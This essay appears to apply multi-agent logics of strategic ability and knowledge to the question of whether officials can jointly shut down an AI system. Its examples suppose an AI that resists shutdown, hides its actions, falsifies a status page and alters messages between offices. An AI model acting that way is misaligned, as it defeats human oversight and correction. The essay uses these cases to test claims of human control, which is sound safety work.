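Team reasoning is one theory of how people coordinate. Each person asks "what should we choose?" instead of "what should I choose?". Thom, Afzal and Gold (2022), in *Testing team reasoning*, explain it with a game in which two players each receive 2 if both choose Hi, 1 if both choose Lo and nothing otherwise. Nearly everyone chooses Hi. Team reasoning recommends Hi because both players receive the most when both choose it. Asking only "what should I choose?" doesn't settle the choice, because Lo is better if the other player chooses Lo.

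Team reasoning can also favour an option with a lower payoff. In one of Schelling's games, two players must choose the same card from four, three worth 10 and one worth 9. The players cannot tell the three 10s apart, so if both pick a 10 they match a third of the time, for an average of 3.3. If both pick the 9, they always match and get 9. Officials choosing among several equally good shutdown windows and a slightly worse one could use the same reasoning to settle on the worse one.

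Thom and colleagues tested people on six-card games of this kind. The players could not talk, and the computer shuffled the cards separately for each of them, so they could use only the payoffs to coordinate. In the first experiment, 632 students played ten games online. The researchers tried to make half of them feel part of a team, for example by matching partners on nationality and political preference and by entering each pair in a shared lottery. This had no detectable effect on how close the students felt to their partners or on how they played. Students in the team group made the team-reasoning choice in 4.82 games on average, against 4.94 for the others.

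In the second experiment, 220 people came to a laboratory, each with a friend, and played 20 games either with that friend or with a stranger. Friends chose the same card in 4.63 games on average and strangers in 5.24, a difference that was not statistically significant. Random choice would give about 3.3 matches. I calculate from the published payoffs that two players who both used team reasoning throughout would match in 13 or 14 games on average, so both groups were much closer to chance.

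An analysis of the players' choices classified 46.4 per cent of the strangers as team reasoners, but only 20.6 per cent of the friends. Friends seem to have tried to predict each other instead, but with little success, because their ratings of how their partners approached the game did not match the partners' own accounts.

I would not use these results to estimate how often regulators would match. The experimenters removed every label and position that could serve as a focal point, whereas real agencies have named procedures and past practice, and can usually call each other. In other respects the students had an easier task. Each had only one partner, whose interests were identical to their own, while a state may hope that another state will bear the burden of a shutdown. Thom and colleagues warn that strangers in a laboratory may be a poor guide to colleagues in a workplace. Still, the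 results give some reason to doubt that officials can do without a rule just because they know each other well.

Labels don't always help either. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024), in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, found that players readily coordinated on an action of a different kind from the rest when no action was prominent, but failed to do so when some were. An emergency plan that relies on members choosing the odd one out could therefore fail if it also lists some famous options.

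### Messages as moves

A modeller can make communication one of the actions in the game instead of assuming that the members can or cannot talk. *Dynamic Epistemic Logic Games with Epistemic Temporal Goals* (2020) does this for public announcements, which change only what the players know. Each informative announcement rules out at least one possible state of affairs, so a model that starts with 50 possible states allows fewer than 50 such announcements. If the players take turns and the initial situation is fixed, finding strategies for a team is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can therefore do it with a reasonable amount of memory, but may need a very long time.

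The two offices need to know each other's plans. Announcing facts would not help, because they already know every fact about the current state. Suppose office 1 can send the message "A" or "B" before the two offices choose their windows. If the messages have no fixed meaning in the model, the offices face the same problem as with the inspector's signature. They could use "A" to mean window A or window B, and eliminating inferior strategies rules out neither code.

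The modeller therefore has to specify what a message means, which is reasonable for officials who share a language. Ghaderi and colleagues do this in their later paper with informing actions, through which one agent tells another whether some fact holds. Here, office 1 could first lock in its window, which makes the choice a fact, and then inform office 2. It also helps to settle who speaks first, since two offices that send "A" and "B" at the same moment still haven't agreed.

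Talking can also take time that the offices do not have, though Hawke assumes that communication is instantaneous. In the two-office example, if the offices spend the first round exchanging messages, a resisting AI takes the system to *lost*. The same exchange does no harm in the version where waiting is safe. If the AI can block or alter messages, the model should include those actions, and a plan that depends on a message then fails on some outcomes. With "always A", the offices do all their talking before the emergency, when the AI may have no reason or opportunity to interfere.

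## What must the members know to use a strategy?

A rule such as "always A" lets the two offices coordinate, but it helps only if window A works. Suppose the AI runs in one of two data centres. Window A stops it only in the northern one and window B only in the southern one. The state *run* splits into *runA* and *runB*, named after the window that works. If both offices choose the working window, the system halts whatever the AI does. After any other pair of choices, including both choosing the wrong window, the system stays in the same state if the AI complies and moves to *lost* if the AI resists.

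⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt* is true at both states, because (A, A) wins at *runA* and (B, B) wins at *runB*. But if neither office knows which data centre the AI is in, the offices cannot follow the plan "choose the window that works". They have to use the same pair at both states, and every pair fails in at least one.

A game has imperfect information if players cannot always tell which state they are in. We model this by specifying which states look alike to each player. Jamroga (2015) notes in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* the standard assumption that a player has the same actions in states that look alike, since different actions would let the player tell the states apart. A strategy is uniform if it prescribes the same action in all states that look alike to the player. If the player remembers the past, a uniform strategy must prescribe the same action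 after any two histories of equal length that look alike at every step.

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, give the example of a traveller at a fork who knows that one road leads to prosperity and the other to death, but not which is which. She knows that a winning choice exists but can't identify it.

The offices likewise know *that* a winning pair exists, because each state they consider possible has a winning pair. To know *which* pair to use, they would need one pair that wins in all of those states. The two conditions differ in the order of their quantifiers, as in strategy logic.

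### Adding knowledge to ATL

In *Cooperation, Knowledge, and Time*, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2003) made an early attempt to combine knowledge and ability by adding knowledge operators to ATL. In the resulting logic, alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL), Kₐψ means that agent a knows ψ, and other operators express what everyone in a group knows and what is common knowledge. ATEL can express, for example, that Bob cannot open a safe until he knows the combination.

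The natural way to write "the offices know how to halt the system" in ATEL is to put a knowledge operator in front of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt*. This formula is true at *runA*, so it expresses only that the offices know a winning pair exists.

A worse problem arises if play begins in a state *start*, where the offices can only wait while the AI picks a data centre out of their sight. ATEL allows non-uniform strategies, so "choose A at *runA* and B at *runB*" counts as a strategy, and ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F *halt* is true at *start*. The offices also know that they are at *start*. By ATEL's definitions, they therefore know that they can ensure a halt, although they have no plan they could carry out. In Jamroga's version, a bank robber does not know the code to a vault, but in ATEL the robber can open it and knows this.

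Van der Hoek and Wooldridge saw part of the difficulty. They wrote that a rational agent should make the same decision in situations it cannot tell apart, but that ATEL seemed unable to express this, because it can express what an agent can bring about but not what the agent will do. They proposed a formula for the weaker condition that the same actions be available in such situations. Under this formula, an agent has an ability exactly when it knows that it has it. Ågotnes later showed that the formula and the condition do not correspond. We can see one reason if we add a state *run0*, in which neither window works, and treat the offices as a single player. The same actions are available in all three states, but at *runA* the player has an ability without knowing it, because for all it knows the state is *run0*.

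Jamroga and van der Hoek (2004) argued for a more careful definition of an allowable strategy when agents act under uncertainty. They distinguished between knowing that one has a suitable strategy and knowing what that strategy is. They proposed two modified logics, one for agents with bounded memory and one that covers both perfect and imperfect memory.

Jamroga and Ågotnes addressed this more directly in 2007 with constructive knowledge. In their logic, strategies must be uniform and formulas are true or false of sets of states. The ordinary operator K evaluates a formula separately at each state an agent considers possible, so a different strategy may work in each. The constructive operator evaluates it at the set of all those states, so a single strategy must work from every one of them. At *runA* the offices have ordinary but not constructive knowledge that they can ensure a halt.

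The constructive operator needs care with negation. No single strategy ensures a halt from both *runA* and *runB*, so the offices constructively know that they *cannot* ensure a halt, even though "always A" would halt the system at *runA*. Jamroga points out that a statement can be constructively known without being true, unless the statement is that some coalition has an ability.

### Objective and subjective ability

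Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability, each implying the ones before it. The table shows which levels the offices have in four situations. In the second situation, the offices also consider *run0* possible.

| Claim about the offices | at *start* | at *runA*, but *run0* possible | at *runA* | at *runA*, data centre known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| some plan would work, even if they could not follow it | true | true | true | true |
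| some uniform strategy works from the actual state | false | true | true | true |
| they know that such a strategy exists | false | false | true | true |
| they know of a particular strategy that it works | false | false | false | true |

The second row is objective ability, which an outside observer with complete information would attribute to the offices. The fourth row is subjective ability, which requires the strategy to work from every state the offices consider possible.

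A verifier with access to the hosting records could prove objective ability and issue a certificate, but the offices would still not know what to do in an emergency. If the certificate includes the instruction "choose A", and the offices trust it, they have subjective ability too. To support a claim of control, the verifier should therefore prove the fourth claim or give the offices the strategy along with the proof.

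### What the members remember

Coalitions in ATL gain nothing from memory under perfect information, but they can gain a lot from it under imperfect information. Suppose the system stays where it is after any unsuccessful pair of choices, even if the AI resists. If the offices remember what they have done, they can both choose A in the first round and both choose B in the second, which halts the system in either data centre. Without memory, they see the same situation every round, so they repeat the same choice forever.

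Jamroga has a similar example of a doctor whose patient has one of two diseases with the same symptoms. The doctor can give the treatment for either disease or order a blood test. She can ensure a cure if she remembers the result, but not without memory, because a strategy that orders the test whenever the patient shows these symptoms will order it again after the result arrives. Even without memory, she can ensure that in the next state she is able to cure the patient, since she can identify the right treatment when she reads the result.

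Therefore, even if a coalition can reach a state from which it can achieve its goal, it may not be able to achieve that goal from its current state. The backward computation for ATL assumes that it can, so it can give wrong answers here. Allowing unlimited memory makes the assumption hold again, but then no algorithm can decide every such formula.

Even when members have unlimited memory, the standard definition leaves out their past observations when one ability formula is nested inside another. Suppose a screen shows the data centre for one round and then goes blank. Offices that remember what it showed can still halt the system. But if we evaluate φ, the formula for their ability to ensure a halt, afresh at *runA*, the standard definition uses only how that state looks now, and φ is false.

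In *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici propose evaluating formulas at whole histories instead. They prove that this makes a difference for subjective ability, but not for objective ability or under perfect information. Power kept while running, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(*run* ∧ φ), has this nested form. On the standard reading, the offices would lose control when the screen went blank, however good their notes were. That reading might be more accurate, though, for an agency with high turnover and poor records.

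### What a group knows

So far the two offices have been equally ignorant. Now suppose office 1 can see which window works and office 2 cannot. Whether the group knows what to do depends on how we combine its members' knowledge.

- *Everyone knows* something if each member knows it. At *runA*, office 2 considers *runB* possible, so it is false that everyone knows that A works.
- *Common knowledge* is stronger still, so the offices lack that too.
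- *Distributed knowledge* is what the members would know if they pooled everything. Office 1 can rule out *runB*, so the offices have distributed knowledge that (A, A) wins.

The offices still have to pool what they know. If waiting is safe, office 1 can report "A". If it is not, a message that takes a round arrives too late, and the offices have distributed knowledge of a winning strategy but no way to use it. Jamroga describes distributed knowledge as a potential that the group may be unable to use, since the model need not include a step in which the members share what they know.

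Van der Hoek and Wooldridge give a formula for the missing condition. It requires that if a group has distributed knowledge of a fact, meaning that the fact follows from its members' combined information, the members can cooperate to ensure that they all eventually know it. In one of their examples, two agents need three messages before both know such a fact. An oversight specification would need a deadline, because "eventually" is too weak for an emergency.

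Knowledge can also go out of date. The same paper notes that knowing a safe's combination today guarantees that you can open it later only if the combination stays the same. Similarly, office 1's report is useless if the AI can move to the other data centre while the report is on its way.

Office 2 can learn where the AI is without a message if it can watch office 1 choose a window and knows that office 1 always chooses the one that works. Huang and van der Meyden (2014) make each agent's strategy part of the state, so formulas can express what agents would know if they were aware of the strategies others are using.

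Sometimes it isn't enough for every member to know that a strategy works. Suppose both offices have learned that the AI is in the north, but office 1 thinks office 2 may have missed the news. Both know that the plan "both choose A" would work, but office 1 cannot be sure that office 2 will follow it, because if office 2 had missed the news, it would not know that the plan works. Common knowledge removes this doubt and every further doubt of the same kind. Jamroga adds that a group with common knowledge of which strategies work needs little further coordination, because its members can rank all their joint strategies in advance and always use the highest-ranked one that works.

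### Losing an ability by joining a coalition

Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel (2015) argue in *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* that the law about larger coalitions fails in several versions of ATL with imperfect information. They show why with a shell game in which a shuffler hides a ball under the left or right shell. The first guesser sees where it goes and the second does not.

In one version, only the second guesser may pick a shell. Neither guesser can win alone, but together they should be able to, because the first can tell the second where the ball is. Under definitions that require everyone in the coalition to know the winning strategy, however, they lack this ability. In the other version, the first guesser both sees the ball and picks the shell, so she can win alone. Jiang and colleagues claim that under most existing definitions, she loses this ability when she forms a coalition with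 the second guesser, who does nothing.

That second claim depends on whose uncertainty a strategy must respect. In Jamroga's definition, each member's strategy has to respect only that member's own uncertainty. The first guesser may therefore use the strategy "pick the shell you saw the ball go under", which wins in both positions, so the coalition keeps the ability. She can't use that strategy if the definition makes her act as though she shared her partner's ignorance.

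A small change to the game produces the loss under Jamroga's definition as well. Suppose the second guesser thinks the shuffler may have pocketed the ball. The coalition's strategy must then also work if the ball was pocketed, and no strategy does. The pair therefore cannot win, even though the first guesser can still win alone and the second has no way to interfere. By this standard, a technical agency that knew how to halt an AI system would lose that ability by forming a coalition with a press officer who wasn't sure a halt was possible.

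Jiang and colleagues restore the law by basing group ability on distributed knowledge. A member's action may depend on anything the group as a whole can tell apart, and the strategy has to work only in states that no member can rule out. Adding a member can only remove states from this set, so a larger coalition again has at least as much ability as any coalition it contains, and disjoint coalitions can again combine their abilities. They also prove that if a coalition can ensure that something holds in the next state, it can ensure that it will then have distributed knowledge of it. This can fail for goals with no fixed date. For example, a group might be able to ensure that a server goes offline at some point without ever knowing when it did.

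The repair assumes that members share information freely while the strategy lasts. Jamroga observes that one can translate such a logic into one with only individual abilities, and Bulling and colleagues object that its coalitions are in effect single agents. In the two-office example, the offices have the ability at *runA* under the repaired definition even when no message can arrive in time. ATL already overstated the group's power by letting one protagonist choose for everybody, and the repair also gives that protagonist every member's observations.

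### Logics of know-how

Naumov and Tao give each of the three claims its own operator: S for "a strategy exists", K for "the coalition knows" and H for "the coalition knows how". They use distributed knowledge throughout and consider one step at a time. H is true if a single joint action of the coalition achieves the goal in every state consistent with the members' pooled knowledge.

In one of their examples, agents a, b and c each vote left or right and the majority decides. In the actual state, choosing right achieves the goal. Agents a and b together cannot rule out a state in which they would need to vote left. Agents b and c cannot rule out a different state, but voting right succeeds there too. Each pair controls the outcome and knows that it does, but only b and c know which way to vote. For the council of five under the three-vote rule, we would likewise have to check which groups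 of three know which way to vote.

Naumov and Tao give a complete set of axioms for the three operators. Larger coalitions know how to do at least as much as smaller ones, and disjoint coalitions can combine their know-how. A coalition always knows, in the distributed sense, whether it knows how. The two offices could therefore pool their information, discover that they had no usable plan, and start looking for the missing fact before an emergency. One office alone may not be able to discover this.

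Real plans usually take more than one step. In *Distributed Knowing How*, Liu and Wang (2025) say that a group knows how to achieve a goal if there is a strategy that the group distributively knows will end and achieve it. The strategy may use actions of individual members, of subgroups or of the whole group. Some group actions can't be split into separate parts, such as two people manoeuvring a couch through a narrow doorway. Know-how can also be spread over time. If one mathematician can prove a lemma and another can prove a theorem from it, together they know how to prove the theorem.

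Their example of two doctors combines divided knowledge with divided skills. A patient has two illnesses, and each doctor can treat one of them. The right treatment for each illness depends on whether the patient also has the other, and each doctor is unsure about the illness she can't treat. Neither therefore knows which treatment to give, but their pooled knowledge leaves only one possibility, so together they can each pick the right one.

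In this logic, the law for combining disjoint coalitions fails because the plans take several steps. One coalition's result may no longer hold by the time the other has achieved its own. So two agencies that each know how to complete half of a shutdown may not know how to complete all of it.

The logic also differs from ATL in that agents outside the group do not affect the outcome of the group's actions, whereas in ATL they are potential opponents. This matters when an AI resists. Since actions may have several outcomes, a modeller could still list both *halt* and *lost* as possible results of an attempted shutdown, but would have to work out in advance every way the AI could interfere.

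### Ministries, rival states and humanity

Distributed knowledge is a reasonable starting point for a ministry. Its staff are on the same side, and an official who sees which window works has both a duty and a channel to report it. The other officials need only an order to choose A, provided that they trust it. Jamroga lists this among his forms of group knowledge as the "leader" case, in which one member identifies the strategy for everyone. It may still fail if the report and the order don't arrive in time to deal with the emergency.

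Two rival states are different, because each may want to hide what it knows. A joint shutdown requires knowing where each state's AI systems are, but those locations are military secrets, so assuming that the states pool their knowledge would overstate what they could do together. If each will act only when it is sure that the other will, they need common knowledge. A well-known result about coordinated attacks, which van der Hoek and Wooldridge discuss, is that no number of messages can create common knowledge if any message might get lost. A public announcement that both sides witness can create it, and so can a meeting in one room. The states therefore have a reason to agree on procedures in person before a crisis, because communication may be unreliable during one.

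For humanity as a whole, "everyone knows" and common knowledge are too strict to be useful, since both fail if even one person is uninformed. Distributed knowledge is too weak a requirement because it pools what everyone knows, including what some engineers, spies and saboteurs would never share. Like the all-human coalition itself, it is therefore useful mainly for negative results.

A claim that a group can control an AI should name both who must know the strategy and who must carry it out, since these may be different people. In Jamroga's example, a company cannot recognise the state of its market. Neither of two outside experts alone can tell it what to do, but in one phase of the market they can advise it correctly if they combine what they know.

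The distinction between knowing a strategy and acting on it matters when the AI supplies the information. The AI knows which data centre it is in, so it has constructive knowledge of how the offices could halt it. If a specification requires only that *someone* know the strategy, the AI's knowledge satisfies it, even if the offices don't know the strategy. The same is true if the definition pools several agents' knowledge and the AI is one of them. It is easy to include the AI by mistake when it is the offices' main analyst.

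Suppose instead that both offices read the data centre from a status page that the AI controls. The AI may show "north" in both *runA* and *runB*, in which case the offices cannot tell the two states apart. Pooling what they know does not help, because both have read the same page. A modeller who assumes the page is accurate will then wrongly conclude that the offices can distinguish the states and know how to ensure a halt.

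An independent power meter that only office 1 can read would restore the offices' distributed knowledge. But if office 1's report reaches office 2 through a network that the AI runs, the AI can alter it. The offices would still count as able to ensure a halt under a definition based on distributed knowledge, because its model contains no messages. The verifier should therefore use a model that includes the messages and check whether office 2 learns which window works before it has to choose.

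## Can people carry out the strategy, and can a verifier find it?

A coalition counts as able in ATL even if its strategy contains a different instruction for each of a million situations and its members could never memorise it. People in an emergency work from something more like a checklist. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano therefore proposed natural strategies, which are ordered lists of condition-action rules. At each step, the agent takes the action in the first rule whose condition holds. The last condition is ⊤, which is always true, so some rule always applies.

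Take the version of the two-office example in which waiting is safe, and add an alarm that both offices can see. Each office could follow this list:

1. *alarm* → choose A
2. ⊤ → wait

*Natural Strategic Abilities in Voting Protocols* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Malvone, 2020) measures a strategy's length by counting the symbols in its conditions, excluding parentheses. The strategy here has two conditions of one symbol each, so its length is 2. "Always A" has length 1. If an office may act only when a colleague has confirmed the alarm, the first condition becomes *alarm* ∧ *confirmed*, and the length rises to 4.

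The bounded formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩≤k F *halt* means that C has a natural strategy of total length at most k that ensures a halt, whatever the other players do. In the original two-office example, the formula is true at *run* for the two offices when k is 2, because both can follow "always A", but false when k is 1, because each office needs at least one rule.

The limit applies to the combined length of all members' rule lists, which is awkward for large institutions. If all 101 members of an assembly follow a two-rule list like the one above, the total length is 202, although nobody has to remember more than two rules. A limit for each member would better test whether people can carry out the plan.

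The AI should have no such limit. It has none when people are the coalition, because players outside the coalition may do anything. But ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩≤10 F *lost* means only that the AI has no *short* strategy for getting out of control. It doesn't rule out a long one that the AI could follow.

Rules can also refer to the past. *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2024) allows a condition to be a regular expression, which describes a pattern in the history. "There has been an alarm at some point" becomes ⊤\*·*alarm*·⊤\*, where the star allows any number of repetitions. This condition has seven symbols and the default ⊤\* has two, so the strategy "once there has been an alarm, choose A" has length 9. The paper also allows random choices. In the two-server game, "choose L or R with equal probability" is a single rule of length 1.

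### What an election demands of a voter

Jamroga and colleagues applied the measure to vVote, an electronic voting system used in the 2014 election in the Australian state of Victoria. Voters take home a receipt and can later compare it with a public web page. This check protects the election only if enough voters do it, and the researchers argue that people who find a security mechanism tiresome will avoid it if they can.

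| What the voter does | Length | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| votes and checks the receipt | 15 | 9 |
| the same, with two optional checks | 21 | 13 |
| votes and checks the receipt, comparing serial number and preferences separately | 17 | 11 |
| votes and checks the receipt, comparing every symbol separately | 29 | 9 + (2n + 1) + (2m + 1) |

In the last row, n is the length of the serial number and m is the number of candidates. With a ten-character serial number and eight candidates, the voter needs 47 steps.

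Three of these rows describe essentially the same task in different amounts of detail, yet the length of the strategy almost doubles. A limit such as k = 20 therefore means little until the modeller decides how much a single action covers. The office's "choose A" adds nothing to the length of its strategy, even if it stands for two signatures, a phone call and a walk to another building.

The measure also doesn't account for how hard an action is. An attacker who infects a voting machine and then replaces a vote has a strategy of length 6, less than half the length of the voter's, because the model treats "infect" as one action. The measure is more useful for comparing two procedures described in the same detail. Here it shows that the two optional checks add six symbols and four steps.

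### Strategies for a problem that grows

In *Computationally Feasible Strategies*, Dima and Jamroga (2023) object that any fixed limit is arbitrary, since there is no clear reason why a recipe of ten symbols for buying a coffee should be short enough and one of eleven too long. They propose looking instead at how the effort grows with the size of the problem.

The definitions start with an infinite family of world models, for example one for each possible number of data centres. A general strategy is a program that takes a model and a history and returns an action. The agents have *uniform* ability in polynomial time if they can win in every model of the family with the same programs, one per agent, and no program's running time exceeds some fixed power of the size of its input. *Adaptive* ability lets them use different programs for different models.

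The two kinds of ability differ in a game about logical formulas. A refuter secretly picks one clause of a formula, such as "x₁ or not x₂". A second player assigns true or false to the variables one by one, seeing only which variable is next, and wins if one of these values makes the clause true. To be certain of winning, she needs values that satisfy all the clauses at once.

She can win quickly for any one formula that has such values by reading them from a list. But a fast program that won for every such formula would solve the satisfiability problem quickly, which is possible only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. So she has adaptive ability in polynomial time, but not uniform ability unless P = NP. She also has uniform ability in exponential time, because the program can try every combination of values.

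A shutdown could have the same structure. Suppose every copy of an AI system needs several sites to run, and an office can cut the power to at most 20 sites. To stop every copy, the office has to choose sites that include at least one needed by each copy. This is the hitting-set problem, and nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case, even though the solution is just a list of at most 20 sites. The office can spend months computing a new list if the AI's layout changes once a year, but if it changes every hour, the office needs a program that finds the list quickly for any layout.

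Dima and Jamroga require only that a suitable program exists, and note that the agents may be unable to verify that it wins. Their time limit covers running the program but not finding it. An office could therefore have uniform ability in their sense and not know which program to install.

No algorithm can decide uniform ability in general, even for a single agent with only one action, so a verifier may not be able to help. The proof takes an arbitrary computer program and builds a family of models that represent longer and longer stretches of its run. The agent "can ensure" that the program never finishes exactly when the program runs forever, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it runs forever.

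### Action costs and degrees of success

Short rules can still prescribe actions that people lack the resources to perform. *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions* (Aruta, Improta et al., 2025) introduces HumanATL, which gives every action a cost and every agent a budget that is never refilled. Its ability formulas limit a strategy's total cost to b and its length to k.

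When a wrong choice does no harm, two offices that do not know which data centre the AI is in can halt it by trying A and then B. If each attempt uses 3 units of each office's resources and each office has only 5, they cannot make a second attempt, so they can no longer guarantee a halt. Waiting must also use no resources if oversight is to go on indefinitely, because using even one unit per round will eventually exhaust any supply.

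HumanATL also allows propositions to be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The value of an ability formula is the highest degree that the coalition can guarantee. Suppose *supplied* is the proposition that essential services continue. If the offices' best plan keeps *supplied* at 0.7 or above on every outcome, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G *supplied* has the value 0.7. This means that the plan always keeps services at least "70 per cent supplied", as the modeller defines it, not that services continue with probability 0.7.

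In the paper's example, a drone must carry an object to a rescue zone with a second drone's help while a hostile drone pursues it. The plan may have complexity at most k = 2 and use at most b = 5 units. The first plan uses 6 units, so the second drone hovers during the last step to save one. But the rule that applies at that step requires both drones to ascend, so the revised plan does not follow the stated rules. The example also measures complexity by counting rules instead of symbols, so its complexity of 2 is not comparable with the voter's 15. The software counts a formula as true only if its degree is 1, which discards most of the information that the degrees were meant to add.

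### The cost of checking

The limits on strategies also affect how much work a verifier must do. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (Malvone, 2023) collects the known results for model checking, which means deciding by algorithm whether a formula is true in a given model. In the table, "no memory" means that agents choose actions based only on the current state.

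| Logic | Perfect information, no memory | Perfect information, memory | Imperfect information, no memory | Imperfect information, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | polynomial time | polynomial time | Δ₂ᵖ | undecidable |
| ATL* | polynomial space | doubly exponential time | polynomial space | undecidable |
| strategy logic | polynomial space at most | non-elementary | polynomial space | undecidable |
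| ATL with natural strategies | Δ₂ᵖ | polynomial space | Δ₂ᵖ | polynomial space |
| strategy logic with natural strategies | polynomial space at most | polynomial space at most | polynomial space | polynomial space |

Δ₂ᵖ is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a subroutine that answers questions like satisfiability in one step. Known methods for these problems, and for those that need polynomial space, can take exponential time. "Non-elementary" means no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the running time. Malvone leaves the three "at most" entries blank, but they follow from the results for imperfect information, because perfect information is the special case in which no two states look alike.

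Under perfect information, limiting the length of strategies makes verification harder. Ordinary ATL requires only that some strategy works, and the backward computation finds one directly. With a length limit, the verifier has to find a working strategy that is short enough. Under imperfect information with memory, the limit helps, because only finitely many strategies fit within it and the verifier can in principle try them all.

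Trying every list is rarely practical. If conditions can use 13 different symbols and the agent has three actions, there are at most about 1.5 billion memoryless lists of length up to 5, and at most about 4 × 10¹⁸ of length up to 10. Many of these are nonsense or duplicates, but the number of useful lists also grows exponentially.

Some fragments of strategy logic are easier to check than the full logic. Malvone mentions a fragment with one goal at a time, which is no harder to check than ATL*, and a smaller fragment with simple goals, which is no harder to check than ATL. In the two-office example, the formula in which office 2 responds to office 1's plan without knowing the AI's plan has only one simple goal. Nash equilibrium needs a goal for each agent, so it falls outside both fragments.

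### Why the model becomes too large

Checking an ATL formula takes time polynomial in the size of the model, but the model lists every state and every joint choice, and that list grows exponentially with the number of agents.

The council of five can vote in 2⁵ ways and the AI has two actions, so there are 64 joint choices at *run*. With an assembly of 101, there are about 5 × 10³⁰. The number of states grows in the same way. If each of 20 officials can be unaware, alerted, ready or unavailable, the model needs 4²⁰ states, about a trillion, before it includes anything about the AI.

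Most of this detail is often unnecessary. If 51 loyal members face 50 possible defectors and only the number of votes matters, the modeller can replace the individual votes with one total for each group. The loyal members' total can take 52 values, the others' total can take 51, and the AI has two options, which makes 5,304 joint choices. The smaller model gives the same answer because the members of each group are interchangeable, which they would not be if some of them saw different evidence.

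### Two partial views and an endless memory

The undecidable entries in the table do not depend on very large models. Dima and Jamroga explain this undecidability with a three-player game based on a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer whose head moves along a tape of cells.

An adversary secretly picks one cell or the boundary between two neighbouring cells. Players 1 and 2 must signal, step by step, when the head arrives at that cell, leaves it or crosses that boundary. A wrong signal leads to an error state. Player 1 cannot tell a cell from the boundary on its right, and player 2 cannot tell a cell from the boundary on its left.

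A player who cannot tell two cases apart must give the same signals in both. Player 1's signals for the first cell must therefore also be correct for the boundary between the first and second cells, player 2's signals for that boundary must also be correct for the second cell, and so on along the tape. The players can avoid an error in every case only if their signals match the machine's run. If the machine halts, they have no correct signal left to give, so they can avoid an error forever exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that decided whether they have this ability would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

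When the machine runs forever, the players' winning strategy is easy to compute, because each player only has to simulate the machine for as many steps as have passed. So a strategy can be easy for the players to carry out even though no algorithm can determine in every case whether one exists.

This means that no tool can be guaranteed to answer for every model in which members have different partial views and unlimited memory. Some questions about partly informed offices can still be decided, and the example with two data centres is small enough to solve by hand.

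Hierarchical information is one restriction that restores decidability. It requires that the members can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. Malvone names it as a decidable class that researchers have analysed for strategy logic. The ranking breaks the chain in the Turing machine game. If office 1 sees everything office 2 sees, any two cases that office 1 confuses also look alike to office 2, so a chain of confusions links only cases that office 2 already confuses. A department that passes selected reports to a minister may have this structure, but two rival states with separate intelligence services do not.

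A verifier can also check for a strategy when all actions are public. If everyone sees every action and each joint action has one result, members can be uncertain only about the starting state. There are finitely many possible starting states, so the verifier can keep track of what each member still considers possible. For the two offices, the AI's actions would have to be visible too, which is a strong assumption about a system that may be trying to hide them.

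### What the tools can do

MCMAS is a model checker for multi-agent systems. It first supported ATL, and later extensions handle knowledge and strategy logic. STV handles strategies under imperfect information. VITAMIN, a newer open-source program with a web interface, lets researchers add logics as separate modules.

*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (Aruta, Malvone and Murano, 2024) adds natural strategies to VITAMIN. The module generates candidate strategies, starting with the shortest. For each candidate, it removes from the model every transition that the strategy rules out, then checks whether the goal holds on all remaining paths.

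The authors recommend keeping k at 10 or below for one agent, and lower for several. If no strategy works, the module has to try every candidate before it can return a negative result. They therefore suggest running ordinary ATL first, because it can quickly establish that a coalition has no strategy of any length, and so no short one.

They also report steady response times "even for models with millions of states", which is hard to reconcile with the program's design. The program reads the model as a matrix with one entry for every pair of states, so a million states would need 10¹² entries, but the test computer had 16 GB of memory.

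For strategies with memory, the module looks only five steps ahead. The HumanATL paper gives a search depth that is always sufficient for "until" goals. In the worst case, this is 768 steps for the three-state, two-office model with k = 2 and no budgets. Five steps may be enough for a quick shutdown, but a five-step search cannot support a claim that people keep their power indefinitely.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, June 2026) describes a tool that avoids the exhaustive search by having a language model propose strategies. Qwen3-32B reads a description of the game and proposes a natural strategy without memory, which VITAMIN then checks. If the strategy fails, the language model receives an explanation and can try again. The tool accepts only strategies that pass the check, so a bad proposal wastes time but cannot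 produce a false proof.

The authors built 4,211 test problems and report results for 1,411 of them. The language model proposed a strategy that failed in 41 cases, and proposed none in 72 cases where, according to ATL, a strategy existed, perhaps a long one. The other 92 per cent counted as correct. The authors left out a further 51 problems where the output was unusable, often because the answer was cut off. Counting these as failures lowers the success rate to about 89 per cent.

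The paper compares its running times with those of NatSTV, an earlier tool for natural strategies.

| Tool | States | Coalition size | Limit k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timed out |
| language model and VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| language model and VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
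| language model and VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

The new tool clearly handles larger models, but the comparison overstates its advantage. A higher k enlarges an exhaustive search, but it also allows more acceptable answers for a program that only has to find one good strategy. So k = 100 in the last row doesn't show that the problem was hard.

The new tool is also less informative when it fails, because the language model may have missed a strategy. Claims about what an AI *cannot* do, such as the claim that it has no strategy for reaching *lost*, therefore still need an exhaustive method or a negative answer from ordinary ATL.

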